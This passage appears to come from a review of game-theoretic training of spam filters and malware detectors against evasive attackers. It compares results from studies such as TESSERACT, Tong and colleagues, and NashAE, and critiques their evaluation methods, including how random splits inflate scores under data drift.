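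A much simpler method often beat both 2011 models on the Enron mail. It trains an ordinary classifier on classes of words, so that the filter records whether an email contains "money" or any of its substitutes. An attacker who swaps one of these words for another therefore doesn't change the filter's input. On LingSpam the simple method did relatively poorly, though the ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate there.

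The results show how much accuracy a game model can lose when it is built for the wrong kind of change. They are less clear on whether the 2011 models still beat an ordinary SVM under substitution, because the researchers plotted the error rates and mainly discussed how their own methods compared with the rest. Their winning learner also had an advantage because it was trained against the same attacker it was tested against.

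Filter designers usually keep only the most informative words, which makes training easier and reduces overfitting. In the same paper, Li and Vorobeychik simulated the attack on naive Bayes, SVM and neural-network filters with different numbers of words, and found that the number with the lowest error tends to be higher when attackers respond. A filter that uses fewer words leaves attackers more substitutes that it does not check. This concern applies to several experiments on game models, including the spam test of Rota Bulò and colleagues, which kept 1,000 words.

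In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) object that the games of 2009 and 2011 need features that can take any value, while spam filters and many malware detectors record only whether something is present. The paper adds a baseline relevant to the question of even weights, an SVM that penalises its single largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights. In theory, this penalty suits an attacker who is penalised for each changed word, because the largest weight determines how much a single change can achieve.

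Li and Vorobeychik's game-trained classifier significantly outperformed this SVM, the ordinary SVM and the 2011 Stackelberg models. So using a good model of the attacker can probably have benefits beyond spreading the weight. They also found that filters built by iterative retraining on simulated attacks were considerably robust to several mismatches between the simulated attackers and those used in testing.

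### Attackers with uncertain costs

Even a spammer who behaves exactly as the game describes may have costs that the provider does not know. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer, 2013) models this uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the attacker's possible cost parameters. The solution of the game is a Bayesian equilibrium, which the paper compares experimentally with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

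Regression predicts a number instead of a category. To use it on spam, a designer can label legitimate mail 0 and spam 1 and predict the label. Each spammer then wants the predicted value to be close to some target z, and minimises

c(w·x′ − z)² + ‖x′ − x‖²

where c says how much reaching the target matters compared with leaving the email alone. A large c describes the same kind of spammer as a small attacker-cost parameter. If s is the original prediction for an email, setting the derivative to zero gives the prediction after the attack:

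s′ = (s + c‖w‖²z) / (1 + c‖w‖²)

With ‖w‖² = 4, a target of 0 and an original prediction of 1, a spammer with c = 1 lowers the prediction to 0.2. If c is instead 0 for half the spammers and 2 for the other half, the average is still 1, so a Nash learner that uses the average computes a prediction of 0.2 for every email. But half the emails stay at 1 and the other half fall to 0.11, so the average prediction is 0.56 and no email ends up at 0.2.

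Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, tested this on SpamBase. In each of ten runs, they drew 500 training emails and 500 test emails at random and changed the test emails according to a Bayesian equilibrium, with costs drawn from the prior. The Nash learner treated the prior's average as certain. The ordinary learner used ridge regression, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They ran the test with normal, gamma and lognormal priors and measured the typical size of the prediction error.

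Ridge regression, which ignored the attacker, and a Nash learner with the right average cost for the attacker both had fairly low errors when the attacker's costs varied little. Both failed when the costs varied a lot, while the learner that Guo and colleagues trained for the Bayesian equilibrium had a lower error.

The normal prior, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, gives a negative c about one time in six, which describes a spammer who wants to miss the target. The pattern also appears with the gamma and lognormal priors, which have no negative values.

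The design favours the Bayesian learner by giving it the exact distribution that the test attacker's costs come from. A real provider would have to guess that distribution, just as the designer of a Nash model has to guess a single value. Because the split is random, the test mail is also no newer than the training mail. The experiment measures error in predicted numbers, which does not show how much more spam would reach the inbox.

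Newer spam experiments have not tested a wider range of attackers. In their 2025 tests across four collections, Cao and colleagues assume that every sender wants their email classified as legitimate, and give the sender a loss function of the same form as the learner's. Their test emails are real messages from other collections, so the results do not show how the filters would perform against a spammer who probes the filter, swaps synonyms or has a loss function that the designer misjudged.

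## How far the results carry over to malware

Several groups have trained malware detectors as players in a game. But the assumptions in the email experiments about how an attacker can change an item fit malware less well than spam.

### Why malware is harder to model

Changing a few words in a spam email still leaves an email, but changing a few bytes in a program may make it crash or do something different. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, suggest that the risk of breaking the program may be the main difference between attacking malware detectors and attacking image classifiers. An attacker can recolour any pixel and still have a valid picture. A pixel can also change slightly, whereas a program either makes a particular system call or does not.

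The 2011 and 2012 games on email penalise the squared distance between the old item and the new one. With yes-or-no features, this is the number of features that change. Adding 200 harmless elements that a malicious program never uses would therefore incur a penalty of 200, although the malware works as before. The penalty for removing the one component that carries out the attack would be only 1, even though this makes the malware useless to its author.

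Labels are also harder to get for malware. Most people can recognise spam by reading it, but an analyst may have to run a suspicious program to learn what it does. According to the original *TESSERACT* paper (Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), antivirus verdicts on an Android app take about a year to settle. The extended *TESSERACT* paper of 2024 cites an estimate that an average company can label only 80 files a day by hand. Slow labelling strengthens the case for preparing a detector in advance instead of relying on retraining.

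### Modelled changes and real files

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether training a detector against modelled changes protects it from attacks on real files. They treated detection as a Stackelberg game and approximated its solution by repeatedly retraining the detector on simulated attacks.

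The experiments used four SVM detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, check which paths exist in the file's internal structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version uses the numbers themselves, and the other records only whether each number is zero.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors in two ways. In the first, a modelled attacker changes a file's list of features directly, without producing a file. It minimises

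f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²

where f is the detector's score, x₀ is the original list of features, and λ plays the role of the attacker-cost parameter. In the second, an automated attack alters real PDF files and checks on an isolated machine that they still behave maliciously. The researchers then ran this file-altering attack against 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows the share of these files on which the attack failed.

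| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on modelled changes | Hardened on altered files | Modelled changes, essential features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Training on modelled changes was enough to protect the content detectors. It also helped the structure detectors a lot, but 38 of the 100 files could still evade one of them and 30 could evade the other. The version of PDFRate that uses yes-or-no features withstood this attack without any hardening, so the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of training method.

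The last column shows a partial remedy. Tong and colleagues looked for features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. They found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among PDFRate's 135. Preventing the modelled attacker from changing these features closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. Ordinary statistical selection would have missed most of them, because a feature that malware needs may also be common in harmless files. When the researchers made a linear SVM keep only eight features, just three were essential to the malware.

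Hardening on altered files gave the best protection for SL2013, but it did not generalise to an attack that only adds features. In most cases, the detectors hardened on altered files caught none of these attacks, while those trained on modelled changes with the essential features fixed caught all of them. This supports a central idea of the email games, that a learner can benefit from a rough model of the attacker. However, training on modelled changes made the numerical version of PDFRate less accurate on unaltered files, with an AUC slightly below 99%, compared with above 99.99% for file-based hardening. Most of the loss came at low false-alarm rates, where a detector has to operate in practice.

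The experiment did not include a Nash model, the 2011 Stackelberg models or Invar-SVM. Tong and colleagues chose retraining because it was the only defence that worked with all four detectors.

### Malware detectors trained as players

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as bilevel optimisation, the mathematical form of a Stackelberg game. For each malicious Windows program, the attacker looks for a change that keeps the program working and gets it classified as harmless. The learner looks for the detector with the lowest average loss on the changed files.

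They too approximated the solution by iterative retraining. The detector is a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, and an automated attacker learns by trial and error which changes get past it. They retrained the detector until the attacker found nothing new, which took three to five rounds. They compared the result with an ordinary random forest and one retrained only once. The table shows the share of malicious test files that the attacker got past each detector.

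| Malware family | Ordinary detector | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Repeated retraining made a large difference for two of the three families and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered files, which rose from 0.90 to 0.98 for Strab.

The samples are small, however. Each family has 250 malicious and 250 harmless files, and the percentages imply about 50 malicious test files per family. The 1.89% for Strab is one file out of 53. If the attacker fails on all 48 files, the true evasion rate could still be about 6%. The reported average number of attempts per successful attack on Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure comes from that single file.

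The same automated attacker produced both the training and test attacks, and the researchers chose the three families because that attacker had done well against them. Tong and colleagues found that protection against one attack may not extend to another. The evidence that the process reached an approximate Nash equilibrium is weak for the same reason. One search program ran out of successful changes, but a different attacker might have found a better response.

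The attacker in this game also has a different goal from the attackers in the Potsdam games. It incurs no penalty for changing a file as long as the file still works, and it succeeds when the learner fails. The training is therefore close to worst-case training, and its success provides little evidence about whether a realistic attacker-cost parameter helps.

*A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents NashAE, which detects malware from encrypted network traffic instead of files. It combines logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree and a neural network. The learner chooses how much weight each model gets, and the attacker chooses how to mix several attack methods. The learner tries to minimise the share of attacks that succeed and the attacker tries to maximise it, so this too is a zero-sum game. The researchers approximate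 its equilibrium by optimising each side's weights in turn.

NashAE was tested on two traffic collections, each split 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets. Against an attacker that adapts its mix of attacks, NashAE detected about 80% of the attacks on one collection, while Omni, an advanced detector that is not trained as a game, detected 22%. This gap matches the paper's headline advantage of 58 percentage points. NashAE's lead over NashRL, a game-based method from the 2020 work on fake reviews, was only 2.5 points on that collection and at least 15 points on the other.

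On one dataset of unaltered traffic, NashAE's published precision, recall and F-measure match those of AdaBoost, a standard way of combining classifiers, to four decimal places. On the other dataset, they match those of bagging, another standard method, just as closely. A copying error seems likely, so it is unclear how much accuracy NashAE loses when nobody attacks. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks change traffic features under certain constraints and do not modify the traffic directly.

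*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020) uses a game to choose among existing antivirus tools, not to train a classifier. An organisation can run only a few of 86 tools, none of which detects more than 84% of the vulnerabilities in the data. If it always runs the same tools, attackers can exploit what those tools miss. Suppose tool A catches 90% of attacks on one weakness and 10% of attacks on another, and tool B does the reverse. An attacker who knows that the organisation runs only A can succeed 90% of the time by exploiting the second weakness. If the organisation chooses between A and B at random for each file, the attacker succeeds only half the time.

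In the model, the defender moves first and chooses a probability for each possible set of tools. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not which set will run, and picks a vulnerability v to exploit. If the defender runs the set s, the payoffs are

defender: −(1 − p(s,v)) · r(v) − γ_d · c_d(s)

attacker: (1 − p(s,v)) · r(v) − γ_a · c_a(v)

Here p is the probability that the tools detect the attack, r is the severity of the vulnerability, c_d is the tools' false-alarm rate, and c_a is the difficulty of the attack. The two γ values are the weights each side gives to its costs. MacQueen and Wright estimated the detection rates from 3,515 malicious files.

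With one tool at a time, the best fixed choice gave the defender a payoff of −3.528 and the best random choice gave −2.341, a loss about a third smaller. With two tools, the payoffs were −2.601 and −2.270. Random choice also had to beat every other baseline, because the optimiser had already considered each baseline as an option and the comparison used the same estimated detection rates as the optimisation. These gains assume that the model is right, which would have to be tested on new malware.

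*Android Malware Detection as a Bi-level Problem* uses a similar design, evolving a set of detection rules while a second search generates artificial malicious patterns that escape them. This search acts as the attacker and writes new examples, as in the 2024 spam filter of Benfield and colleagues, so the benefit depends on whether the patterns resemble apps that somebody would build. Jurečková and colleagues also describe a 2022 detector that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 33.2 gigabytes of malware in a minimax game against a learning attacker.

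### How random splits inflate scores

All of these results depend on how the researchers chose their test files. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of that choice in the original *TESSERACT* paper, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They rebuilt or reran published detectors, including a linear SVM that uses the presence of permissions, system calls and similar features in an app, and a random forest that uses patterns of calls between functions.

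With random ten-fold cross-validation, the SVM had an F-measure of 0.91 and the random forest 0.83. Training the same detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016 lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of every family in the training set, so the detector only has to recognise variants of programs it has already seen. In real use, new families appear after training.

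Pendlebury and colleagues give three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that only recent versions of Android offer.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

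The last rule matters because the F-measure depends on the proportion of malicious files, just as it depends on the proportion of spam in email. A detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F-measure of 0.71 when 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.89 when 90% are.

They measure decay by the area under the performance curve over time (AUT). With F-measures f₁ to f_N in N successive months, this is

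AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₖ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2

so monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6.

The extended *TESSERACT* paper covers 259,230 apps and tests detectors trained on 2014 data over four years. The linear SVM had an F-measure of 0.85 in random cross-validation but an AUT of 0.50 over the 48 months. A neural network with the same features scored 0.84 and 0.49. The SVM's yearly AUT fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and fourth.

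Windows programs and PDF files changed much less. A detector of Windows malware had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and a PDF detector had 0.97 over ten weeks, although the researchers note that ten weeks may be too short to show drift. If equilibrium training mainly helps when data change a lot, it should help most on Android, but none of the experiments by Tong, Jurečková, Zhuang and their colleagues used Android apps.

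### Checking the malware games against the rules

| Study | Training files older than test files? | Harmless and malicious files from the same period? | Share of malware in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | no date order stated | not stated | 54% of the unaltered test files |
| Jurečková and colleagues | no date order stated | not stated; the files come from different collections | about 50% |
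| Zhuang and colleagues | no date order stated | not stated | not stated |
| MacQueen and Wright | no separate test files | not stated; the files come from different collections | not applicable |

The share of malware among the files does not affect the evasion rate, which counts only malicious files. But when malware is rarer, false alarms make up more of the files a detector flags, so its precision falls. The repeatedly retrained detector for Strab had a precision and recall of 0.98 on unaltered files, half of them malicious. If malware made up 10% of the files and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.84.

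Taking harmless and malicious files from different collections is a more serious problem for Jurečková and colleagues. Their harmless files come from a data set published in 2018 and their malicious files from one published in 2025. If the files also date from different years, the detector may have partly learned to recognise the year. That could help explain why even the ordinary detector classified every unaltered Mokes test file correctly.

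None of these studies tests an equilibrium-trained detector on malware strictly newer than its training files, so they don't show whether a Nash or Stackelberg model stays accurate longer than an ordinary detector as real malware changes. The 2016 PDF experiment with the Nash SVM comes closest because its test files came later in the collection, but about half of the files were malicious and the experiment measured resistance to a simulated attack.

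### Drift and evasion in newer Android studies

Researchers still find large drops in performance in time-ordered tests. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained models to identify Android malware families, and the models did substantially worse on later years than in random cross-validation. *TIF* (2025) tries to reduce this decay by ordering the training apps by date and training the detector to rely on patterns that stay stable over time. This uses real past changes instead of a modelled attacker.

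Work that combines drift with deliberate evasion is recent. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) notes that researchers had studied the two problems separately but had not tested how well detectors that adapt to drift withstand attacks. The paper examines one detector that adapts from older, labelled apps to newer ones with few labels.

*REPLICANT* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. It uses a time-ordered test with about 10% malware and reports 379,680 attempts to evade detectors with real apps. It combines active learning, in which analysts label selected new apps for retraining, with adversarial training, in which the detector also learns from simulated attacks. The combined method keeps active learning's performance over time and adversarial training's robustness. This description suggests that the lasting accuracy came mainly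 from the new labels and the resistance to attack mainly from the simulated attacks. Adversarial training resembles the retraining that approximates a Stackelberg game, but the study does not compare Nash and Stackelberg models with ordinary ones.

*REPLICANT* also points out that drift in malware is partly evasion, since malware writers keep adapting to detectors. A game model could try to predict those adaptations. But Android malware also drifts because the operating system changes and because entirely new families appear, and a modelled attacker that makes limited changes to existing apps would not produce either kind of drift.

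### What a game-trained detector would have to beat

The extended *TESSERACT* results provide a benchmark for the missing test, because their linear SVM is the kind of ordinary baseline that the email experiments used. Without updates, the SVM has an AUT of 0.50 over four years. Retraining it monthly on every new app raises the AUT to 0.79 but requires 201,490 labels, about seven years of work at 80 files a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps the detector is least certain about each month raises the AUT from 0.50 to 0.63 and requires 1,993 labels over the four years, about 25 days of work.

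A Nash SVM that nobody updates would therefore need to raise the AUT by about 0.13 to match an ordinary SVM that receives roughly 42 new labels a month. The email results give some reason to expect an improvement but less reason to expect one this large, because the email models' lead shrank as the training set grew, and the *TESSERACT* detectors trained on tens of thousands of apps.

Without using a game model, *TESSERACT* raised the share of malware in the SVM's training set from 10% to 55%, which makes the detector flag more apps, much as lowering the threshold does. The AUT over four years rose only from 0.496 to 0.505. If a game model did much better on the same apps, a shifted threshold would be unlikely to explain the gain.

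The test is feasible because the apps come from a public archive, the *TESSERACT* code is open, and the SVM works almost as well with 10,000 features as with two million. The hardest part would be choosing the attacker-cost parameter. *TESSERACT* tunes its detectors on the last four months of the training year. That is longer than the few weeks that were not enough to find the right value for email in 2012, but still short compared with the four years the detector would have to work.
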